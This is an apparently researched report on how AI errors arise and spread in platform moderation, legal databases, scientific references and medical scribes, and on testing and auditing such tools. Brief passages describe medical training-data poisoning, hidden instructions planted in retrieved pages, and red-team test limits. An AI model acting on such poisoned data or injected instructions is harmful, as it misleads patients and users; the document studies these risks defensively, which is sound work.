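No Kings is a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. New York time. The account was unavailable for about 90 minutes, and the organisers regained full access at 5:33 p.m., according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

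Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot traffic. Meta didn't say who was operating the tool. On this account, the error came from a security system reacting to the pattern of the tool's requests, not from a language model misjudging a post.

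The threshold still caused the same kind of mistake as in content moderation. Fast, regular reading is a reasonable sign of a malicious bot as long as few honest users do it. As more people let AI agents read websites for them, more of this traffic will be harmless, and a fixed limit will catch more innocent accounts.

Automation also corrected the error. Meta said that an automated review caught it about an hour later. That is fast compared with the week Hanson waited, but losing an account for an hour matters more during a one-day campaign. The harm from a wrongful suspension depends heavily on its timing, which an error rate doesn't capture.

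### Election ads and Lula's accounts in Brazil

Before Brazil's election on 4 October 2026, Amnesty International submitted 15 test ads in Portuguese to Facebook to see whether its moderation would stop election disinformation. Facebook's moderation missed more than half of them, according to Amnesty's *Brazil* (2026). Amnesty made sure none went live. Fifteen ads are too few to estimate how much disinformation gets through, but they show that false ads could pass in a country where Meta had good reason to be careful.

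The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained of the opposite error. On 10 October, it accused Meta before the Superior Electoral Court of favouring Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its filings alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. They also cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president", as Wallace reports. Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

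On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, it found Meta's first answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including having a person check any automatic restriction on either campaign's ad account within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

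Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied, partly because it hadn't explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. They argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined the explanation of technical faults. But an accidental fault can easily hurt one side more than the other, because a fault in a shared system usually affects similar posts, and one candidate's supporters tend to share the same phrases and links. Deliberate bias would produce the same pattern, so telling the two apart would require Meta's internal records. The public evidence also doesn't show whether a language model, an older classifier or some other system restricted the posts.

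Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. By 3 November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta. Federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit against the company over account takedowns.

Few users can get a court to act within days, and a court order may not be enough. Luã Cruz, litigation director of the group CTRL+Z, says in LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta’s AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* that Meta sometimes never restores closed accounts, and that it often obeys Brazilian court orders only after higher courts get involved and the fines exceed the cost of ignoring them.

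## How errors return through databases, search and training data

An invented citation or a false medical claim can outlast the document where it first appeared. Suppose a chatbot makes up a reference and a journal publishes a paper that cites it. A search engine indexes the paper, another researcher's AI tool finds the reference and cites it again, and a developer later trains a new model on both papers. The law professor Eldar Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026) that AI errors already spread through professional knowledge this way until nobody can tell them from facts.

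An error can reach another model through retrieval or through training. In retrieval, the model works from search results, so a false page can affect answers within days, as soon as the search engine indexes it. Removing the page from the index largely stops the effect. Errors spread more slowly through training, because developers collect the text months before they release a model. They are also harder to correct, since deleting the page doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer has to retrain the model or filter its output. Users also can't trace an answer back to the page.

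### A fake opinion on Westlaw and Lexis

In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached to his ruling one of the opinions ChatGPT had invented, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the full text anyway, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They also turned its citations into links, which led to other invented cases. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the fake opinion and added disclaimers.

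By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that mention suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw on 797. Both databases have occasionally linked a fabricated case to a real one with the same reference number, and Lexis is introducing a system to block such links. The companies can only flag fabrications that someone has noticed, so an order that cites a fake precedent gets no warning if nobody objects.

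The quarantine seems to have worked for *Varghese*. Only one other court has cited it, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and warned about fake cases. But *Varghese* is probably the best-known fake case in American law, and lawyers are much less likely to recognise an obscure one.

### References to papers that don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for titles that matched no known work. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some titles unmatched, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate before language models were widely used. By August 2025, this excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal papers of PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science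 and law. For all of 2025, they estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections.

Many papers had a few invented references each, and hardly any had mostly invented ones. Editors and moderators removed few of them. About 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained.

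In a stricter audit published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to NZ Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277, or 0.36%, in early 2026 (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*). Zhao and colleagues found a larger increase, of at least 2 percentage points in every collection, but both teams found the steepest rise from mid-2024.

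Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as references in other papers. Someone who looks up an invented title there may find an entry and conclude that the work exists. The audit by Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that had spread widely could have passed. It is unclear how such references spread. Two papers may cite the same nonexistent work because one copied the other, or because both authors asked the same model.

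Fabricated references often appear in review articles, which shape clinical guidelines, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. But a sentence that cites a nonexistent reference may still be true, and the audits counted references without checking whether they affected treatment decisions.

Government reports have had the same problem. In May 2025, a White House commission published a report on children's health that cited fabricated sources, probably generated by AI. Officials first dismissed these as formatting issues, then released a revised version, as Haber recounts.

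### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a medical condition to see where the false information would go. The condition, bixonimania, supposedly gives people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. In early 2024, her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that the entire paper was made up.

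By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some chatbots suggested it to people who described the symptoms without naming the disease. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that it came up only after the chatbot had ruled out allergies and other common causes. Then a peer-reviewed paper cited a preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. After that, she says, chatbots treated it as more firmly established.

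She designed the experiment to show students how training data shapes a model. Retrieval is the more likely explanation for the first answers, because they came within months of the posts and Copilot searches the web. Her account doesn't show how much the peer-reviewed paper changed the chatbots' answers, or whether its authors had heard of bixonimania from a chatbot or found the preprint themselves.

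The preprint server has since removed both papers. According to Futurism, a ChatGPT response to the journal *Nature* in 2026 described the condition as probably made up, but a response a few days later described it as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

### When search tools find AI-written pages

Chatbots already commonly cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. An AI-written page can be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

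In an experiment reported in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), 67% of the available pages were AI-written, but they made up more than 80% of the search results. The answers stayed about as accurate as before. Deliberately harmful pages were a bigger problem. A standard keyword search method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models blocked more of it. A page or clinical note can also contain hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents.

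A model can also retrieve its own earlier answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a question and a set of web pages. They then had the model turn an answer into an article and added it to the sources for the next round, for up to 30 rounds. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article could start the process, because the models cited their own text more often than other pages of similar quality. Without such articles, the answers stayed varied.

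The researchers left out questions with one correct answer, so the simulations show a loss of variety, not a growth in falsehoods. Chance partly determined which answer survived. When the researchers asked for the best streamers on Twitch, one streamer who appeared in half of the first answers eventually appeared in all of the later ones, while another who had been common at first disappeared. Similarly, one of several reasonable opinions on a disputed medical question could come to look like the consensus. The real web would probably converge more slowly, because people keep publishing new pages, which the simulations did not include. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a marketing company that studies how brands appear in AI answers.

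### False medical text in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced one in every 100,000 tokens (0.001%) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, but scored as well as unaltered models on the usual medical benchmarks. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

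The team also built a screening tool that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but roughly one in five of its alarms was false.

An attacker can repeat the same falsehood about a chosen topic, whereas accidental errors are more scattered, and correct text about the same topic usually outnumbers them. Accidental errors would therefore probably do less damage than an attacker's falsehoods if they made up the same share of the training data. An AI scribe's mistakes also sit in private records, which developers can't collect from the open web. Those mistakes could still reach a model that a hospital or vendor trains on the records.

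Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when developers train each new model on the output of the last, the text becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original. They called this model collapse. Part of the cause is sampling. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens, a new die weighted to match those rolls would never show a 2.

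Rare facts are the most likely to disappear when models train on text generated by earlier models. Suppose a fact appears once in the original training text, and each model generates the next model's training text, of the same length, by sampling facts at the frequencies it learned. The fact has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation and about a 73% chance of being gone after five. Once it is gone, no later model can recover it from the generated text.

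If developers keep the original text and add generated text to it, the fact stays in the collection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps repeated training stable. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that adding data only delays it. Keeping the original data protects rare true statements but does not remove false ones, so a model that avoids collapse could still repeat an invented legal precedent.

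### Haber's claims against newer measurements

Haber sees uniformity as the main difference between AI errors and human ones. A model can give many lawyers the same invented precedent, which then looks like a consensus. There is some evidence of such repetition in programming, where 43% of the software packages that models invented kept recurring when the same question was repeated. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for one person's birthday, so uniformity depends on the kind of error.

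Haber also claims that contamination is already systemic. The audits support this for scientific reference lists in the sense that the problem affects many fields and most kinds of journal, though at a low rate. They don't show that false claims have become accepted knowledge. In all 979 court cases cited in the article, somebody caught the error. The article attributes these cases to attorneys, but most of the American entries in that database involve people without lawyers.

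The article defines a ripple as an ordinary error that persists and that others build on. Haber concedes that ripples are hard to prove, because an error that someone finds has been stopped, and warns against taking a lack of known cases as proof that there are none. The warning is reasonable, but a lack of known cases can't support the claim that ripples occur either.

Only the simulations by Druck and Smith follow a loop from a model's own output back to its later answers. Bixonimania is the closest example outside the laboratory, but people planted it, and the only evidence for the last step is its inventor's impression. ChatGPT's fake opinion reached both legal databases, but no one is known to have relied on those copies. It is an inference that invented references return through training. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers train models on the same open-access papers, but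 they did not test whether any model had learned an invented reference from them.

There is even less evidence that errors generally increase as models improve. That claim rests on a New York Times report from May 2025 about newer models that hallucinated more. OpenAI has since reported significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5. Spracklen and colleagues found that open models invented software packages at an average rate of 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. Five newer models had rates of 5.0% or less, though none clearly beat the best model of 2024.

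Better models can still produce more errors in total if people use them much more. This may be why invented references kept increasing through 2025 even though models and search tools improved.

### Five stages for stopping the spread

Haber adapts a five-stage plan from an American government guide to handling cyberattacks. The first four stages each deal with errors that got past the one before, and the fifth keeps the other four up to date.

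| Stage | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop the model from producing the error | Better training text; tools that look up citations |
| Containment | Catch the error before the user relies on it | Users must confirm that they checked a citation before exporting it |
| Control | Keep the error from gaining official authority | Lawyers certify whether they used AI; courts train clerks to spot invented citations |
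| Mitigation | Correct decisions and records that the error has affected | Citation services and medical record systems track known errors |
| Resilience | Adapt the rules as the technology changes | Licensing boards update their guidance every two years; a national centre collects anonymous reports |

Containment has some experimental support, but it takes extra time. In a study by Gosline and colleagues that Haber cites, people found more errors when the software highlighted doubtful passages. They still identified only 54% of the omissions, and checking for inaccuracies lengthened the task by up to 61%. Control depends on opponents, clerks and judges, the same people who missed the invented precedents in the Georgia orders. Haber acknowledges that prevention through retrieval works only if the database is clean.

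The quarantine on Westlaw and Lexis is the best working example of mitigation. Two companies could protect most American lawyers from *Varghese* because nearly all of those lawyers use one of the two databases, and a fake case has a name that software can search for. The same approach would be harder in hospitals because they keep their records in many separate systems, and an allergy missing from a record leaves no name to search for.

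## What testing before release can and cannot show

If an AI scribe omits an allergy from a patient's notes, the error is hard to trace once other records have copied it, so a hospital has good reason to look for such faults before doctors start using the scribe. In a pre-release assurance process, the hospital first writes down what the scribe is for and who will use it, for example drafting notes of English-language consultations for a family doctor to read and sign. Staff list the hazards, such as a missing allergy or a record of an examination that never took place, and set a tolerable rate for each. They test the scribe against those rates, release it to a few doctors before the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

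*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lets whoever owns the workflow choose the acceptable error rates. A hospital might tolerate a wrong appointment date in 1 note in 100 but a missing allergy in only 1 in 10,000. The rates also depend on how well people do the same job. In its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, describes discussing this with experts. Some wanted fewer than 1 error in 100 from automated transcription, but clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy themselves.

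### How many clean tests a rare error needs

If a serious error occurs in a share p of notes, the chance that n independent test notes contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

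| Test cases, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row matches a real result from *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, in which Aguirre and colleagues found no fabrications in a model's answers to 60 questions from carers. A model that fabricates something in one answer out of twenty could still produce that result. Even a serious error rate below 1% would allow up to 100,000 serious errors in 10 million notes.

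Unsafe models often pass small tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces one harmful output in 1,000. It has a 73.1% chance of passing a 313-prompt safety test without a harmful answer.

One serious error in 30,000 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The hospital would then need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring the bound below 1 in 10,000. If the vendor fixes the fault and reruns the same cases, a clean result is much weaker evidence, because the developers have adjusted the scribe to those cases.

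Several other things increase the number of cases a hospital needs:

- **More than one hazard.** If a hospital calculates separate 95% bounds for ten hazards, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 50%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires 99.5% confidence for each, which takes about 53,000 clean cases instead of 30,000.
- **Irrelevant cases.** If one consultation in ten mentions an allergy, 300 test notes include only about 30 in which the scribe could have left one out. The upper bound for that error is then about 10%, not 1%.
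- **Missed errors.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the upper bound doubles.

### Small groups and near-identical cases

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 2% of patients have an accent the scribe handles badly, and the scribe makes a serious error in 20% of their notes but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is about 0.5%, so a hospital with a limit of 1% would approve the scribe. A test with 300 typical patients would include about six from this group. Even if none of the six notes had a serious error, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be 39%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1% in each of ten groups, a hospital would need about 300 notes without serious errors from each group, or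 3,000 in total.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that scribes may do worse with some accents and dialects, and with people who speak English as a second language or have speech impairments. Published research provides little evidence on this. Of 30 studies of medical summaries in a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, 87% used only English text, and just two tested the model on data from other institutions or populations.

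Similar test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a vendor records 100 scripts 30 times each, it has 3,000 test cases, but a scribe that makes an error on one recording of a script will often make it on others. With a correlation of 0.2 between recordings of the same script, the formula used earlier for panels of models gives 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 440 independent cases. If the scribe makes no errors in the test, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. More recordings of the same scripts would hardly help, because at that correlation 100 scripts can never be equivalent to more than 500 independent cases.

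*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on real benchmarks, allowing for related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large. A threefold increase is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions.

### A safety case for an AI scribe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, and British railways and the military later adopted them, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. A very short one for a scribe might read:

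- **Claim:** When a patient mentions a drug allergy to a family doctor, fewer than 1 in 2,000 signed notes will omit it or get it wrong.
- **Argument:** The scribe makes this error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such notes, and doctors catch at least half of the errors.
- **Evidence:** The scribe made no allergy errors in 3,000 varied test consultations that mentioned one. Doctors caught 60 of 100 allergy errors planted in drafts.

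Setting the argument out like this makes its weak points easy to find. Each half has 95% confidence, so the whole claim is guaranteed only 90%. The scribe's real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones. Doctors may also check less carefully once they trust the scribe, which is why the MHRA warns against treating human review as a fixed safeguard.

The hospital could instead argue that the scribe makes no more allergy errors than doctors who write their own notes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison as one type of argument. This comparison is closer to what matters for patients, but the hospital would also have to check many doctors' notes.

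### When paperwork replaces evidence

England's National Health Service (NHS) already has two safety standards for digital tools, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the tool. Both require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to assess the risks, and both lead to a safety case. The manufacturer can reuse its safety case, but each hospital needs its own because staff and computer systems differ between hospitals.

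Many digital tools used in the NHS have no documents showing that they meet clinical safety standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the tools with assurance data, 17.3% had documents for both standards and 70.1% had none. These figures cover all digital tools, most of which probably don't use generative AI, and a tool without documents may still be safe. But the organisations reported an average of 83 tools and about one full-time safety officer each, who typically had other duties as well, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, so the officer can't test every tool for rare errors.

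The standards are also out of date. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they don't adequately address AI. Its consultation on changing them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

The second version of the NHS guidance tells hospitals that use scribes to appoint a safety officer, keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and monitor accuracy independently of the manufacturer. NHS England published a third version in July 2026. A national registry, available since January 2026, collects the suppliers' evidence, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete. A place on the registry therefore does not prove that a scribe is safe.

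In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. It asks hospitals to test tools on local data and audit them for bias, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). CHAI describes these recommendations as high-level and open to flexible interpretation. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification assesses how an organisation governs AI, not individual products. It therefore doesn't show how often a particular AI scribe omits an allergy.

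Supporters of safety cases can reply that a poor one can at least be challenged. A hospital can ask the vendor how many relevant cases it tested, how it chose them, who judged the results and how many errors they found. If the safety case leaves any of this out, the hospital knows what is missing before it signs a contract.

### A shadow run in the AI Airlock

Even a well-documented test may not match ordinary use. A shadow run reduces this problem by running the software on real cases while staff work without its output. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test products together, is a rare public example. Its second phase accepted seven products from 51 applicants and ended in March 2026.

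MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes Tortus AI's results from a test of its own scribe. Tortus is also the company behind the study of GPT-4 notes by Asgari and colleagues. Doctors used the scribe as usual, while a separate copy processed the same consultations with two safety systems switched on or off. One system, called the Shell, removes statements that neither the transcript nor the doctor's added text supports. The other blocks instructions that would take the scribe beyond its purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

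| | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported passages, safety systems off | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Unsupported passages, safety systems on | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Notes with an unsupported passage that could affect care, systems off | 56% | 39% |
| Notes with an unsupported passage that could affect care, systems on | 10% | 20% |

The safety systems removed about 90% of unsupported passages in the simulation but only 63% in real use. The shadow run found twice as many notes with a potentially important fabrication as a hospital would have expected from the simulation. The system for blocking instructions helped in the simulation, where testers added text to every case to provoke errors from the scribe, but made no significant difference in real use because doctors rarely write such instructions.

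The two sets of consultations also covered different illnesses. The simulated ones were mostly about infections, while heart conditions were the largest group in a week of real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a partial remedy, weighting test results by how common each type of case is in practice. Suppose a scribe makes errors in 1% of infection notes and 4% of all others. If infections make up 60% of the test but 20% of real consultations, the test average is 2.2%, and the weighted estimate for real use is 3.4%. Weighting can't help with situations the test leaves out, such as a crying child who drowns out the parent.

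A shadow run can't show how doctors respond to the output, because nobody acts on it. How people use the output can matter a great deal. In the British study of health chatbots, the models did far better alone than when people used them. A staged release tests the software and its users together, and limits the damage if something goes wrong.

NHS England allows pilots of up to four months. Twenty doctors who each write 5,000 notes a year would produce about 33,000 notes in that time. If none contained a given error, that would be enough to support a claim that the error occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 notes. But someone would have to check every note against its consultation, which would take 2,500 hours at four and a half minutes a note.

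### Software that marks the tests

Because checking by hand is slow, companies use language models as graders. Tortus used GPT-5.2 to classify which unsupported passages could affect care. Staff didn't see the patients' data during the shadow run, by design, which protects privacy but makes the model's classifications hard to verify. The published results also cover only unsupported text, because Tortus dropped omissions from the planned analysis to keep it manageable.

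A grader that tends to make the same mistakes as the scribe will miss the scribe's errors. Comparing the outputs of two models, as the National Academy of Medicine recommends, has the same weakness. It is better to measure how many errors the grader misses. The most sensitive grader tested by Fox and colleagues caught only 36.9% of omissions. If checking 300 notes with a grader that sensitive led to no confirmed omissions, the upper bound on the omission rate would be about 2.7%, compared with 1% for a grader that caught every omission.

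Clinicians can also check a random sample of the notes that the grader passed. This protects against blind spots nobody thought to test for, but it is slow. If they find no errors in 300 of those notes, up to 1% of the passed notes could still be faulty, even if the grader has processed a million. To measure how well the grader catches rarer errors, the hospital has to rely on planted ones.

### Pilots and test sets for courts and platforms

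Courts and platforms use parts of this process. The randomised trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan was a stronger pilot than most hospitals run, but it didn't count fabricated legal authorities. New York's court rules have no equivalent of the hospital's safety case and leave judges to improvise their own tests.

A court could run a tool in shadow by having it draft orders in cases that a judge is deciding without it, then checking every citation. A platform could have a new model classify posts without removing any, and have reviewers judge random samples of the posts it would remove and the posts it would keep. Meta's promised comparisons with its most experienced reviewers could work this way.

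Public test sets exist for law and content moderation, but they are small. The Colombian law test and the test of reclaimed slurs each have about 300 items. Even a perfect score on either would support only the claim that the error rate on similar cases is below about 1%.

A large platform can collect 30,000 posts almost instantly, and reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each could label them all in 250 hours of work. A judge who signs 500 orders a year would need 60 years to produce as many test cases, so courts would have to pool their orders to measure errors rare enough to require a sample that large.

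## Finding errors after release and correcting every affected case

An AI scribe that passes a test of 3,000 consultations may still make a serious error in one note in a thousand, and its next update may add a new kind of error. After release, a hospital has to notice such an error, stop the scribe and find every patient whose note contains it. How well it can do this depends on what the hospital recorded while the scribe seemed to be working.

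### What to record, and who can stop the scribe

For every note, the hospital needs to keep the version of the scribe, the recording or transcript, the draft and the signed text. Staff use the version to find which notes to search. It has to cover both the model and the vendor's instructions to it, because a change to either can alter the errors. The recording shows what the note should have contained. Comparing the draft with the signed text shows whether the error came from the scribe or the doctor, and whether the doctor caught it.

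Doctors' edits can also help show when an AI scribe has got worse, since doctors may start correcting its notes more. In a pilot by Taylor et al. (2026), reviewers found no significant errors in 94.7% of 356 AI-written notes, and doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. A rise in the hospital's average could therefore just mean that different doctors were on duty, so it is better to compare each doctor's edits with their own past edits. Edits won't reveal an error that doctors overlook, such as a missing allergy.

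Somebody on duty must have the authority to switch off the scribe or return to the previous version without waiting for the vendor. Staff also need to be able to write notes without the scribe.

### How long an audit takes to find a new error

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a scribe for 20,000 notes a day, and an update adds an error to 0.1% of them, or 20 notes a day. Auditors compare 100 randomly chosen notes a day with their recordings. The chance that at least one of the 100 contains the new error is

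1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If an audit has a 9.5% chance each day of finding a faulty note, and the AI scribe writes 20 of them a day, the audit finds the first one after an average of 1/0.095 ≈ 10.5 days. By then the scribe has written about 210 faulty notes. There is a 5% chance that the audit finds nothing for 30 days, by which time 600 notes are wrong. These figures assume that auditors recognise the error in every faulty note they check. If they miss half, the average wait roughly doubles.

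Checking 1,000 notes a day instead of 100 would shorten the wait to 1.6 days, but at four and a half minutes a note, it would increase the work from 7.5 hours a day to 75. Auditors can shorten the wait just as much by choosing the right 100 notes. If the update makes the scribe omit allergies, and one consultation in ten mentions an allergy, all 20 faulty notes are among the 2,000 that auditors can find by searching the transcripts for allergies.

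| Notes audited each day | Type of fault | Average wait | Faulty notes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Any | 10.5 days | 210 |
| 1,000 random | Any | 1.6 days | 32 |
| 100 with an allergy mentioned | Missing allergies | 1.6 days | 32 |
| 50 random, 50 with an allergy mentioned | Missing allergies | 2.4 days | 47 |
| 50 random, 50 with an allergy mentioned | Unrelated to allergies | 20.5 days | 410 |

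An audit of only allergy notes might never find a fault in notes of telephone consultations, for example. Keeping half of the sample random helps auditors find faults that nobody expected, though more slowly.

An increase in an error the scribe already makes is harder to detect. If the scribe used to omit an allergy in 0.1% of all notes and the update doubles that rate, the random audit of 100 notes a day finds an average of six omissions in 30 days instead of three. An alarm set at seven omissions would go off falsely in about 3% of normal months, but would miss the doubling in about 61% of months. An alarm set at five would catch the doubling in 71% of months, but would go off falsely in 18% of normal ones.

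### Reports and complaints

Doctors see far more notes than auditors do, but most doctors don't report errors. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent through an AI scribe's app. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%). Of these doctors, 415 never commented, and one sent 151 comments.

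About 18% of the safety-related comments concerned medication, the largest group. Another 17% concerned sleep medicine, but this was apparently because one sleep specialist commented a lot, so it isn't evidence that the scribe was worse in that field. Notes without comments may also have contained errors, because a doctor can correct an error without reporting it. If significant errors were as common as in the pilot by Taylor et al., about 2,700 of the notes would have contained one. The two hospital systems may differ, but that is far more than doctors reported.

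Managers often don't know how many errors their AI tools make. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. In August 2026, ECRI extended its reporting network for faulty medical devices to AI errors. It investigates each report and can warn manufacturers and regulators, which is useful when many hospitals run the same faulty AI scribe. But Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a warning that many hospitals have no consistent way to link an incident to a particular AI system.

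Incident databases built from news articles depend on what journalists cover and how they word it. The OECD's monitor uses AI to classify the articles it collects. It labelled five articles dated 25 June 2026 about Meta replacing human moderators, classifying three as describing a hazard, one as describing an incident and one as describing neither.

Complaints depend on whether the people affected can find the error. In 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents with AI errors in four felony cases. A judge noticed faulty references in one brief, and public defenders working with a civil rights group found more in another, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. The public defender's office has less than half the prosecutors' budget. Neither the office nor the judges can check every citation the prosecutors file,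 according to a petition quoted in Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. A prosecutor's office may therefore receive few complaints because its opponents lack the time to check its filings.

### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Appeals against moderation decisions produce far more data. By February 2026, two years after the Digital Services Act took full effect, users in the EU had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, as Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

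Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The centre reviewed the disputed content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content, 63% of decisions to leave content up and 35% of account suspensions, though it could review fewer than 150 suspensions.

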